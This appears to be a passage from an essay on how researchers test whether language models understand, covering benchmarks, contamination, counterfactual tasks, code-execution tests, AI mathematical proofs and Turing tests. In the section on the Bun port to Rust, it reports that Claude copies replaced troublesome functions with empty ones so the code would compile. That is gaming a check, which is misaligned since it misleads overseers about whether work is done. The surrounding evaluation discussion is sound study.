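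Planning a rhyme does not show that the model understands what the couplet says. A very simple program could take "rabbit" from a rhyming dictionary, pick a stored sentence pattern that ends in an animal, and fill in the rest. That program would be planning in the full sense, forwards and backwards, without understanding anything about hunger. Nor does understanding require planning, since someone making up verses aloud may start a line with no idea how it will end and still understand every word.

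The experiments give some hints that meaning affects the plan. Many words rhyme loosely with "grab it", and Claude's candidates included "rabbit", which goes with carrots. When Lindsey's team added the "rabbit" feature while the model was writing a poem about rain, it once ended its line with "a timid hare", which suggests that the feature represented something about the animal and not just the spelling. But when they added the "green" feature during a verse about a bot named Claude, the model described the bot as one "who tried to be helpful and green". That line is grammatical and ends on the target word but makes little sense, though a person forced to end on "green" might do no better.

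The original couplet is a fairer example. "His hunger was like a starving rabbit" compares a man's hunger to an animal rather than to the animal's hunger. That could be poetic compression or a mistake made in reaching for the rhyme, and the trace of features behind "rabbit" does not show which. Turing's examiner would ask what exactly the hunger is being compared to, and whether "a well-fed rabbit" would do as well. A model could answer these questions well or badly whether it had planned the rhyme or improvised it.

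## What answering questions shows

Readers can argue about whether a couplet makes sense, but an answer such as "44 metres" is either right or wrong. Answers are therefore easier to mark than poems, but a right answer isn't always good evidence of understanding, because a model can arrive at one in other ways. Suppose a chatbot picks the correct option in a multiple-choice question about a stone that falls for three seconds:

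- The question and its answer may have been in the training text, which researchers call contamination. An examiner can rule this out with a question that nobody had published before training ended, or test for it by checking whether the model can recite the question from its opening words.
- The wording may have given the answer away, for example if 44 metres was the only option that was a distance. To detect this kind of shortcut, the examiner can delete something a person would need, such as the three seconds. A model that still picks 44 metres isn't using the time.
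- A familiar pattern may have happened to fit. A model that multiplies 4.9 by the square of the time whenever it reads about a falling stone will be right on Earth. The examiner can move the stone to the Moon, where this habit gives the wrong answer.

Any published test can be contaminated, meaning that its questions end up in a chatbot's training text. The journalist Ananya reports in *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests* that OpenAI acknowledged GPT-4's training text contained parts of two well-known tests. Companies keep much of their training text secret, so outsiders usually can't check for contamination.

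### A test built to require understanding

In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test that was supposed to be immune to shortcuts. It uses Winograd schemas, pairs of sentences that differ in only a word or two. They are named after an example Terry Winograd gave in 1972, in which a city's councilmen deny some demonstrators a permit because "they feared violence" or because "they advocated violence". The word "they" means the councilmen in the first version and the demonstrators in the second. To see this, a reader seems to need some idea of why a council would refuse a permit. In another pair, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too large or because "it" is too small.

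*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) is a history of the test, written in part by two of its designers. The designers rejected a pair of sentences in which women stopped taking pills because they were either pregnant or carcinogenic, since pills can't be pregnant. They also rejected a pair in which a racecar passed a school bus because it was going so fast, since "racecar" and "fast" often occur together. A machine would see one randomly chosen sentence from each pair, so a rule such as always choosing the nearest noun would work only half the time.

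At the only competition, in 2016, the best of six programs scored 58 per cent on a set of similar pronoun problems. By November 2019 a language model had reached 90 per cent on the schemas, compared with about 95 per cent for people. In a 2011 email to Davis, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had predicted that engineers would find clever tricks for this one type of sentence "without solving the problem of understanding whatsoever".

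Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) looked for such tricks in *Back to Square One*. They further trained a language model called RoBERTa on about 41,000 sentences of the same type from the WinoGrande collection, and it then picked the right noun in 89.7 per cent of the schemas. Next they cut each sentence down to the part containing the pronoun, such as "because it is too large", and had the model choose between "trophy" and "suitcase". Nobody could work out the answer from the fragment alone, yet the model was right 64.9 per cent of the time, so some of the schemas must contain cues. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the owner has to get "it" repaired, or removed, and people often write about repairing roofs but hardly ever about repairing trees.

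These cues explain only part of the model's success. If they settled a share *s* of the schemas and the model guessed the rest, then

*s* + (1 − *s*)/2 = 0.649

which makes *s* about 0.3. The researchers also tried giving credit only when the model got both sentences of a pair right, which a guesser would manage a quarter of the time. RoBERTa did so for 79.4 per cent of the pairs. But models without the extra training did no better than chance on this stricter measure, once the researchers had also allowed for cues. Elazar and colleagues concluded that most of the apparent progress came from practice on similar sentences.

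The designers came to a similar view. Kocijan and colleagues say it was a mistake to assume that, because people seem to use common sense to interpret a pronoun, a machine must too. One could object that the designers raised the standard only after machines had met it. The objection has some merit, since a model that gets both trophy sentences right must somehow take account of which object goes inside the other. But it may be able to do that only when interpreting pronouns, and not when advising someone on how to pack a suitcase.

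Winograd schemas can't settle the question for today's chatbots, because the schemas have been online for years and even GPT-3's training text contained some of them. Rewording the test sentences partly solves this problem. *WinoWhat* (2025) paraphrased sentences from WinoGrande and found that every model tested did worse on the new versions. Memorisation could not explain the whole drop.

### Changing the rules of a familiar task

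To find out whether a model is applying a familiar pattern, researchers change the rules so that the usual answer becomes wrong. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) did this with 11 tasks in *Reasoning or Reciting?* One was addition in base 9, which has no digit 9 and writes the number nine as 10. In ordinary arithmetic, 27 + 62 = 89. In base 9, 7 + 2 makes nine, so one writes 0 and carries 1. Then 2 + 6 + 1 makes nine, and the answer is 100. Anyone who understands carrying only has to carry at nine instead of ten. Other tasks used a version of Python that numbers list items from 1 instead of 0, and chess with the knights and bishops swapped.

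A model could fail because it had missed the new rule, so the team checked for this with easier questions, such as which number comes next in base 9. GPT-4 usually passed these checks but still did much worse under the new rules than under the normal ones. All the models did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in 9 and 11. McCoy's team found a similar advantage for common ciphers. Giving GPT-4 up to 16 worked examples narrowed the gap on addition problems but did not close it.

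Even so, the models mostly scored above chance under the new rules, and those that did better on the normal tasks tended to do better on the altered ones too. Wu and colleagues concluded that the models were partly reasoning and partly reciting. People would probably also make more mistakes in base 9. The team suspected that people would cope given enough time, but did not test any.

Newer models can make the same kind of mistake, at least when they answer immediately. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) removed the trick from 30 popular riddles. In one riddle, a cowboy arrives in town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse's name. In the altered version, he leaves on Monday, three days after he arrived.

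| | Original riddles | Riddles without the trick |
|---|---|---|
| Nine language models | 84.9% correct | 50.7% correct |
| 100 people | 50.5% correct | 80.5% correct |

When the models got an altered riddle wrong, it was nearly always because they supplied a trick that it didn't need.

The researchers also tested for contamination by giving each model the first 40 per cent of a riddle and asking it to continue word for word. The models reproduced up to 43 per cent of the riddles almost exactly. The better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version, as one would expect if it were recalling the answer instead of working it out.

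This evidence has limits. None of the models was in reasoning mode, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro still adapted to most of the altered riddles. The question "How is that possible?" also encourages people to look for a trick, although Fascendini and colleagues accepted unintended answers if they made sense. Small models have trouble with changed rules even in plainer tasks. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), rules that contradicted known facts cut a 7-billion-weight model's accuracy from 74.8 to 41.2 per cent and a 3-billion-weight model's from 64.2 to 36 per cent.

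### Correct definitions, wrong examples

If a pupil explains a rhyme scheme clearly, her teacher will expect her to recognise one. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that we can't always expect the same of machines. In their opening example, GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme. It then completed an ABAB poem with a word that didn't rhyme and, when asked about the rhyme, correctly answered that it didn't.

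Their argument begins with why exams work for people. An exam contains only a tiny fraction of the possible questions, but people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables, instead of five, seven and five, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one or two questions will expose the mistake.

To make this precise, they define an *interpretation* of a concept as a function *f* that marks each relevant piece of text as valid (1) or invalid (0). Let *c* be the correct interpretation and *H* the set of all interpretations that people can have. A *keystone set* *S* is a smallest set of examples for which this holds:

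If *f* is in *H*, and *f*(*x*) = *c*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *c*.

A person who gets all the keystone examples right must therefore have the correct interpretation. But a model's interpretation might not be in *H*. If it agrees with the correct interpretation on every keystone example and differs from it elsewhere, the model has what the paper calls potemkin understanding, after the villages with fake fronts. The paper concludes that exams made for people are valid for models only if models misunderstand things in the same ways as people.

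An exam would also work for models whose mistakes were nothing like people's, as long as none of those mistakes let a model pass. But someone would have to find out what mistakes models make, and they can't learn that from experience with pupils.

To see whether such cases occur, the researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. They then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly:

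| Task | Published "potemkin rate" | Wrong answers | Best and worst model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether something is an example | 0.55 | 28% | 24% and 33% |
| Write an example that meets set conditions | 0.40 | 40% | 23% and 62% |
| Edit something to make it an example, or stop it being one | 0.40 | 40% | 29% and 52% |

The published rate for the yes-or-no task is twice the share of wrong answers, because the researchers scaled it so that guessing would score 1.

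A model could have a slightly wrong idea of a concept and apply it consistently. To check for this, the researchers had each model produce an example or a non-example, then asked it in a separate conversation whether the concept applied to what it had produced. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 32 per cent of cases, and o3-mini, an early reasoning model, in about 1.5 per cent.

o3-mini did much worse in an automated test that started from a standard multiple-choice exam. After answering a question correctly, a model had to write related questions, produce answers to them and mark those answers. o3-mini's marks were wrong by its own lights about a third of the time, close to the average for all the models. Mancoridis and colleagues regard the results as a lower limit on misunderstanding, because a model may also approve its own wrong answers. But a disagreement may be a mere slip. In their example,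 Claude correctly called two people third cousins because their great-grandfathers were brothers, then disagreed with its own answer when marking it.

More seriously, no people took these tests. The argument assumes that people who can define a concept can also use it, but many people can define the sunk cost fallacy (persisting with something because of what one has already spent on it) and still not notice when they commit it. The researchers anticipated part of this objection and did a separate count of only the models that had also classified several examples correctly. Those models did only modestly better on further examples. The researchers also judged that people who understood the concepts would not have made the models' mistakes, but based that judgment on selected examples.

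*CORE* (2025) found a similar gap in mathematics. When GPT-4o got an exercise wrong because of a conceptual error, it could usually still recite the correct definition of the concept.

These results are from older models. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) tested newer ones on a related task, judging whether definitions were correct. In one setting, GPT-5.2 rejected 96.2 per cent of the false definitions but also 83.7 per cent of the correct ones. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 63 per cent of the false definitions and accepted 74.6 per cent of the correct ones. With equal weight on true and false definitions, the two models were right about 56 and 69 per cent of the time, while guessing at random would give 50. This test doesn't show whether the models could apply the concepts, but it does show that a score can be misleading when it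 covers only one kind of question.

### Questions with no answer to copy

The surest way to avoid contamination is to ask something that nobody has answered in print. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished calculations from physicists for *TheoPhysEval*. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. The models worked without human hints and could run programs. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 answers right when it could also search the web, and 46 when it couldn't. Claude Opus 5.5 got 46 right with or without search.

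These answers were numbers too specific to guess, so a cue in the wording could hardly have produced them. Contamination is also unlikely, but the researchers could not rule it out because some of the physicists had used AI tools to solve their own problems. The best evidence against contamination is that several of Astra's answers looked wrong until the physicists found errors in their own solutions. A model that had copied those solutions would have repeated the errors.

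Familiar patterns are harder to rule out, because the problems mostly extend a known result by known methods. Chandra and colleagues call them "turn-the-crank" problems. One concerns an object like a black hole in four-dimensional spacetime, while the published paper on the subject deals with five dimensions. Two weaker models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged, like a pupil using the Earth's gravity for a stone on the Moon. Astra solved the problem, which had taken one of the paper's authors about a day. To do so well without the web, Astra must have memorized many formulas, but physicists do that too, and Astra still had to adapt them.

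*PHYRD* (2026) deliberately makes such changes. Each of its 43 "discover" problems alters an object or condition in a published paper, and the model has to check which of the paper's steps still hold and find new arguments where they don't.

Models have answered mathematical questions that no one had been able to answer. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed more than twenty years earlier. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, it is NP-hard to do even slightly better than a standard approximation method, which means roughly that no fast method for doing so is likely to exist. The proof comes with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

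In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes the first reactions of his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years. She wrote that it "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". A code in this sense rewrites a short message in a much longer form, so that a few spot checks can reveal whether it is intact. Moshkovitz called this one "some alien craziness", different from the field's two usual codes, the long code and the short code.

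The model had no proof to copy, and the wording of the conjecture could not have supplied one. Matching a familiar pattern is also a poor explanation for a construction that a leading expert found so strange. The model did have decades of earlier research to draw on, and people were still making progress. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026) reports that three computer scientists rushed to publish their own milestone amid rumours of the AI proof. But human mathematicians build on earlier work too.

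A system that can check its attempts might also succeed by trial and error, if it makes a huge number of them. But it can't have searched blindly, because a proof with only 100 steps and ten options at each would have 10¹⁰⁰ possible sequences. Something had to direct the search towards promising steps. On an ability-based account, being able to direct searches this way across many problems is a large part of understanding mathematics. Someone with a model-based account would want to know what was directing the search.

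Moshkovitz also complained that the paper was "so horribly written" that nobody could read it without help from AI. Explaining an argument is one of the abilities on Hills's list, and the paper is poor evidence of that ability. But when Moshkovitz asked Astra what one part of the construction was meant to guarantee, it pieced together an answer from claims scattered through the paper. That is some evidence that Astra could follow the argument and restate it.

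A month later the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which extends a conjecture that Bernhard Riemann made in 1859. The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean. Aaronson (2026) announced it under the ironic title *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. The result is very hard to reconcile with the claim that models only stitch together phrases they have seen. It is not evidence against the claim that their words for physical things, such as stones, lack grounding.

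### What a high score can still hide

Melanie Mitchell, who wrote with Krakauer about the debate over understanding, thinks people still misread results like these. In an interview introduced in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she argues that researchers lack adequate methods for measuring machine cognition. She calls AI an "alien intelligence" that works by non-human mechanisms, and suggests adapting the methods psychologists use to study babies and animals.

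One of her cautionary examples is Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst had people ask Hans questions whose answers they did not know, and he could no longer answer correctly. He had been relying on hints that questioners gave unintentionally, so setting him more sums would not have exposed him as long as the person asking knew the answers. A chatbot's user can give similar hints, for example by questioning only the wrong answers until the right one appears.

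According to Ananya, Mitchell has also pointed out that a machine can beat people on a test named after a general ability without beating them at the ability itself. WinoGrande is supposed to measure common sense, but it only requires choosing the noun that fits. A model can also reach a correct answer by a faulty method. Nouha Dziri and colleagues found that models sometimes gave the right product of two numbers after getting the intermediate steps wrong.

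These warnings apply most strongly to tests with few options or published answers. They apply much less to a proof checked by a computer, because the check would catch a faulty step and no examiner could have hinted at the answer. The physics problems fall in between, because their markers looked only at the final numbers, but a faulty method is unlikely to produce 49 correct numbers that nobody could guess.

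Mitchell's argument still rules out treating such a score as a measure of ability in general. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that physicists also have to construct theories, choose questions worth asking and turn them into calculations. In the researchers' experience, models asked for new problems dwelt on details a person would find dull, and when a problem proved too hard, they were poor at switching to an easier one that was still interesting. The researchers could not quantify these impressions, but they pointed out that AI working alone had not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics.

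People who can adapt a calculation about black holes can also work out that a cowboy who arrives on Friday and stays for three days will leave on Monday. A model may be able to do one but not the other, so both abilities need testing.

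## What writing working programs shows

A program has an exact meaning, which is what it does when a computer runs it. Computer scientists define this meaning as the collection of the program's *traces* for all inputs. A trace is the sequence of states the program goes through on one input, such as the values of its variables after each line. People can therefore settle a claim about what a program does by running it.

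The worry that a model's words aren't connected to the things they stand for is also weaker for code. Someone who has never come across a coconut may not fully understand the word "coconut", but the meaning of Python's `sorted` is just the rule for putting a list in order. The worry still applies when a program is about things in the world, as a payroll program is about people and their wages.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a function that returns the second-largest distinct number in a list, and it writes this:

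```
def second_largest(numbers):
    ordered = sorted(set(numbers), reverse=True)
    return ordered[1]
```

`set` removes repeated numbers, and `sorted` orders the rest from largest to smallest. Python counts positions from 0, so `ordered[1]` is the second item. The list [3, 3, 1] is a good test because the function correctly returns 1, while a version without `set` would return 3. On [3, 2, 1] both versions would return 2, so that list wouldn't reveal the missing `set`.

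Passing such tests shows that the program works on those lists, but not how the chatbot came to write it. The function is a common exercise for beginners, so the chatbot could have memorised it from a tutorial. To learn more, an examiner has to ask the chatbot what the function does and how it would need to change in other circumstances.

### A robot on a grid

Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, looked inside a network to see whether learning to predict the text of programs had taught it what the programs do. The programs steer a robot around a grid of 64 squares with five instructions: move forward, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick one up. Each training text described five grids before and after a program ran, followed by the program, but never the robot's positions in between.

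The researchers trained a small language model, with 350 million weights, on 500,000 of these texts. When they gave it new pairs of grids, it wrote a program that turned the first grid into the second for 92.4 per cent of the pairs. They also used probes to try to read three facts from the model's internal activity as it wrote: where the robot would be after the instructions so far, which way it would be facing, and whether an obstacle would be in front of it. The simplest probes were right about 63 per cent of the time and the most complex about 82 per cent. During the second half of training, the probes' accuracy rose together with the share of correct programs.

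Jin and Rinard tested whether the model had stored only a list of the instructions, which the probes had learned to carry out. They gave the instructions new meanings. In one version, for example, "turn right" meant "move" and "move" meant "turn left". They worked out where the robot would have gone under the new meanings, then trained new probes to read those positions from the same model activity. If the model had stored only the instructions, the new probes should have done about as well as the old ones. But the medium-sized new probes were 67 per cent accurate, compared with 79 per cent for the old ones.

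Part of that fall may instead have occurred because the new meanings make the robot's position harder to work out. All five instructions now move or turn the robot, whereas under the original meanings the two marker instructions left it where it was. In a version that avoids this problem by swapping only left and right, the fall was small but statistically significant, from 79 to 77 per cent. However, a model that tracked the original positions would make this version easy too, because the new path is often a mirror image of the old one.

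The control therefore rules out the explanation that the model held only a list of instructions and the probes did all the interpreting, though the probes may still have done some of it. Jin and Rinard also did not alter the model's activity to see whether it would write a different program, as researchers did to see whether Othello-GPT would make different moves, so they did not establish that the model used the positions.

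The experiment also bears on Bender and Koller's argument. They conceded that a model could learn meaning from programs paired with tests, but only if its developers equipped it to recognise and interpret the tests. This network's developers did not build in that ability. But its training text included each program's effects, shown in the second grid, so the result does not show that program text alone would have been enough.

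### Predicting the output

One can ask a chatbot for the trace. For [3, 3, 1], it should say that `ordered` becomes [3, 1] and the function returns 1. A chatbot that answers 3 may have kept the repeated 3, which `set` removes, or counted positions from 1. The trace distinguishes these errors, since `ordered` would be [3, 3, 1] in the first case and [3, 1] in the second.

In CRUXEval, a widely used test, models predict the outputs of short Python functions. Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026), in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, tested models on its published questions and on altered versions. In some versions they changed the inputs, which usually changes the answer. In others they replaced variable names with unrelated ones, or rewrote the code without changing its behaviour, for example by adding lines that never run.

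| | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5 Nano | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published questions | 99% | 97% | 99% |
| Changed inputs | 80% | 97% | 99% |
| Programs with every input right | 56% | 83% | 97% |
| Renamed variables | 76% | 94% | 98% |
| Rewritten code | 76% | 88% | 96% |

Gemini 3 Pro's results are hard to explain by memorisation, because it did as well on the new inputs as on the published ones. Memorisation seems a more plausible explanation for GPT-5.2's results. Its accuracy fell even on the published inputs, from 99 to 76 per cent, when the researchers added some instructions to the prompt. This could happen if the model had memorised the questions in their published form, though the experiment cannot confirm that it had.

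The comparison is also unfair to GPT-5.2 in one respect. Spiess and colleagues ran the models at their default settings, and according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2*, that model produces no reasoning before it answers by default. It therefore probably earned its scores without reasoning first.

A model's performance can depend heavily on the names in a program. A name such as `second_largest` indicates what a function is for, and changing it to `f` removes that hint without changing what the function does. *Evaluating Program Semantics Reasoning with Type Inference in System F* (2025) tested this on a task in which models work out what kinds of input a function accepts and what kind of output it returns. Without the names, even the most robust models, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, kept only 64 and 62 per cent of their original scores.

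In other tests the layout of the code mattered more than the variable names. *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?* (2025) reports that CodeGemma, a small model from Google, predicted 31 per cent of CRUXEval's outputs correctly, and 35 per cent after the researchers renamed the variables. When they wrote out the repetitions of a loop one after another, the figure dropped to 9 per cent, although the program still did the same thing.

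### Training on what programs do

Most models learn about programs largely from the text of the code. In *CWM*, Meta's FAIR CodeGen Team (2025) also trained a model, called Code World Model, on what happens when code runs. They ran Python functions, recorded the variables after each line, and included traces of more than 120 million functions in the training data. The model, which has 32 billion weights, correctly predicted 94 per cent of the outputs in the CRUXEval test when it could reason first and 67 per cent when it had to answer at once. When it wrote out the full trace instead of reasoning in ordinary language, it scored 88 per cent and used less than half as many tokens.

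In a comparison between smaller models, adding the traces to the training raised accuracy on CRUXEval from 45 to 74 per cent, but the share of real bugs that the models could fix in open-source software stayed at about 18 per cent. That share rose to 22 per cent only when the team also added records of AI agents working on software projects. Following a short function is evidently not enough for repairing a large program, where a programmer also has to find the relevant function among thousands.

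Meta's team also tested whether models could tell if a program would ever stop. A trace is finite, so it can't show that a program runs for ever. The model needs an argument that covers the unrecorded steps too. The test had 115 programs that stop and 115 that don't, and for the latter the model had to name an input that would keep the program running. When they reasoned before answering, Code World Model and Qwen3-32B, a general-purpose model of the same size, were both right 94 per cent of the time. When they answered at once, neither did better than if it had answered that every program stops.

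### A list that is too short

Given the list `[5]`, the function sets `ordered` to `[5]` and then tries to read a second item that isn't there, so Python stops with an `IndexError`. Asking why the function fails on a one-item list gives away that it fails, so it is better to ask what the function returns for `[5]`. A chatbot that has found the real cause should also be able to say that the function will fail on `[3, 3]`, because that list has two items but only one distinct number.

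Spiess and colleagues collected inputs that make CRUXEval's programs fail and asked models for the output in the usual way. GPT-5.2 named the right error in 15 per cent of cases, Gemini 3 Pro in 49 per cent and GPT-5 Nano in 72 per cent. For errors like the one on [5], the figures were 25, 62 and 95 per cent. The models often made up a plausible output even though the program would have produced none.

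But the usual prompt is a request for a value, which implies that one exists. When the researchers added a sentence about errors and an example of one, the scores rose to 81, 98 and 88 per cent. So most of the failures came from how the models interpreted the question, not from an inability to follow the code. Anyone who relies on a chatbot to check programs still has reason to worry, because people often don't suspect the faults in the programs they ask about.

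### Changing the rules of the language

The chatbot can repair the function by checking that there are at least two distinct numbers. Suppose the examiner then asks for a version in a language that is like Python but counts positions from 1:

```
def second_largest(numbers):
    ordered = sorted(set(numbers), reverse=True)
    if len(ordered) < 2:
        return None
    return ordered[2]
```

In the Python version, the last line has `ordered[1]`. If the chatbot left that unchanged, the new function would return the largest number without any warning. The 2 in the line above has to stay, because it is a quantity and not a position. A chatbot that added one to every number would write `< 3`, and the function would return nothing for [3, 3, 1]. To get both lines right, the chatbot has to distinguish what the two numbers are for.

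Wu and colleagues had found in 2023 that GPT-4 did worse in a version of Python that counts from 1. Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, made more drastic changes to a small language similar to C. They gave each model a full set of rules and a program, and asked for the final value of every variable. In one version familiar signs exchanged meanings, so that "+" meant subtraction and "<" meant "greater than". In another, letters from an ancient Caucasian alphabet replaced the signs. These are the results for short programs written by people:

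| Model | Ordinary signs | Exchanged signs | Unfamiliar signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 97% | 94% |
| GPT-5-mini | 99% | 79% | 94% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 41% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama 70B | 88% | 2% | 58% |

Misreading the notation is unlikely to explain the failures, because the researchers had checked that the models could match the rules to descriptions in English. The last three rows suggest that the cause is habit, since "+" has a usual meaning that interferes with the one it was given, while a new sign has none. Gemini 2.5 Pro largely overcame the habit in short programs, but in computer-generated programs of about 800 lines its accuracy fell from 69 per cent with ordinary signs to 26 per cent with exchanged ones.

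A model that has to predict every variable in a long program has many chances to make a mistake. Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, therefore asked only whether a program would run and, if not, which rule it would break. Each program had one working version and five faulty ones. On short programs with ordinary signs, the best open models were right about 99 per cent of the time. With exchanged signs, their accuracy fell by roughly 20 percentage points.

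Much of that loss may come from the sign "\*", which means division after the exchange. One of the five faults was division by zero, and a line with this fault now looks like a harmless multiplication. Programs with this fault made up a sixth of the total, so a model that missed all of them could lose about 17 points. Marinov and colleagues did find that accuracy on division by zero fell, and that the most common mistake on short programs was to classify a faulty program as sound. If this explanation is right, the models followed most of the rules but still read "\*" as multiplication.

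Another way to keep models from relying on habit is to test them in real programming languages that hardly anyone uses. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma, 2026) sets ordinary programming problems in five such languages, including Whitespace. Python has between 340 and more than 60,000 times as many public code collections as these languages. They also have almost no practical use, so companies have little reason to train models on them and are less likely to target the test.

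### Half a million lines

The functions in these tests are tiny compared with the software that models now work on. In May 2026 Jarred Sumner used Anthropic's Claude to translate Bun, the program he created to run and package JavaScript software, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, reports that the original had 535,496 lines and that the work took 11 days, with about 64 copies of Claude running at once at the busiest stage. The AI cost around $165,000 at list prices. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year. Rewrites by hand often take longer than planned, and The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how an estimate of nine months can turn into more than two years.

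Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, so he has a stake in the story. But the result is in use. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust files in the copy of Anthropic's coding tool on his computer.

Much of the checking relied on Bun's existing tests, more than 60,000 of them, which made nearly 1.4 million separate checks on one system. They were written in TypeScript, so they could run unchanged on the new version. No test was removed or skipped, and Sumner confirmed by hand that they were running. Before testing could start, the Rust compiler, which turns the code into a runnable program, had reported about 16,000 errors. Other copies of Claude reviewed each change. They saw only the new code and were instructed to find reasons it was wrong.

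Sumner wrote almost none of the code, but the project depended on decisions he made. He chose to translate everything at once and to keep its original structure. He spent three hours working out with Claude how each pattern in Zig should look in Rust, then tried the method on three files before applying it to all 1,448. For most of the 11 days, he read the output and changed the instructions when something went wrong. At one point, when the goal was to get the code to compile, copies of Claude were replacing troublesome functions with empty ones. Empty functions compile but do nothing, so Sumner stopped this by adding a rule for the reviewers.

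The success therefore belongs to the models, the compiler, the tests and an engineer together. Unlike the models in the prediction tests, this system could run the code and see what happened. Even so, a failed test shows only that something is wrong, and random changes to half a million lines would almost never have fixed the problem. The models had to find the causes of thousands of failures, which is good evidence that they could work out what unfamiliar code did. It is weaker evidence that they could have designed Bun, since the old version served as a complete plan.

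The port passed every test but still introduced 19 known faults, all of which the team has fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in the two languages but means something different. In Zig, the program always runs the code in the brackets after `assert`. The Rust compiler leaves the similar-looking `debug_assert!` out of the release version, along with the code in its brackets. One of these lines contained a step that Bun needed to keep track of changed files, so the step ran during testing but not in the release version. This resembles the mistake of reading a swapped "+" as addition, although programmers who move between languages make it too.

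## How to test whether a chatbot understands something

Sumner could check the new version of Bun against the old one. Anyone testing a chatbot's understanding has nothing similar to check it against, and first has to decide what would count as passing. Turing had the same difficulty with thinking. In 1950 he dismissed the question "Can machines think?" as too vague to be worth discussing, and proposed replacing it with a question about a game.

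### Turing's game and its results

In the game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman who are out of sight. The man tries to pass as the woman, while she tries to help the interrogator tell them apart. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. He predicted that in about 50 years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of being right after five minutes.

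In most modern versions of the Turing test, a machine and a person both try to convince an interrogator that they are human. For *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) recruited 126 students and 158 online workers for games of up to five minutes. An interrogator who could not tell the two apart would choose the machine as the human half the time.

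| Machine | How often interrogators took it for the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, playing a character | 73% |
| Llama 3.1, playing a character | 56% |
| Llama 3.1, no character | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, no character | 36% |
| Eliza | 23% |
| GPT-4o, no character | 21% |

GPT-4.5 played an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang, and interrogators chose it as the human more often than the real people it competed against. In a later round of 15-minute games, interrogators chose GPT-5 as the human 59 per cent of the time.

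Without the character, the models did much worse, so the researchers who wrote it deserve part of the credit. Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out what that takes. A newer model did work it out. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, gave ChatGPT 5.2 a description of the game and had it write its own instructions. They then ran 36 games in Finnish, which they had expected to be harder for the model than English. At the end, 17 judges correctly identified the human, 16 mistook the machine for the human and three were undecided. With so few games, the judges' true accuracy could still be as high as about two thirds.

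Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, dispute that any model has passed. They point out that Turing mentioned five minutes as part of a prediction, not as a rule of the game. When they set no time limit, 36 of 37 interrogators identified GPT-4-Turbo. They also ran the original game, in which only 16 of 37 interrogators could tell the man from the woman. They suspect that short games explain other researchers' results, but game length made no significant difference to accuracy in their own data. Their model was also older, and they had told it to write formally. GPT-4o also failed in Jones and Bergen's games, where it had no character to play, though it fooled interrogators about one time in five.

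Even a decisive pass in a Turing test would be little evidence that a chatbot understands physics or Python, because few interrogators test for it. In Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, 61 per cent of interrogators made small talk and only 12 per cent tested knowledge or reasoning. Not knowing something was one of the most reliable signs of a human, so a chatbot that understood thermodynamics could lose by explaining it well. Many of those who judged Eliza, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, to be human did so because it seemed too rude or sarcastic for an AI.

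Jones and Bergen conclude that the game measures how humanlike a machine seems. Segersven and Henttonen describe it as a test of whether a machine can pass as a member of a particular social world. Passing takes real competence, and they think critics who call it surface mimicry underestimate it. But judges may look for the wrong signs. Judges in Finland who relied on stylistic cues, such as a missing comma or the Finnish equivalent of "gonna", were wrong more often than right.

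### A definition with a pass mark

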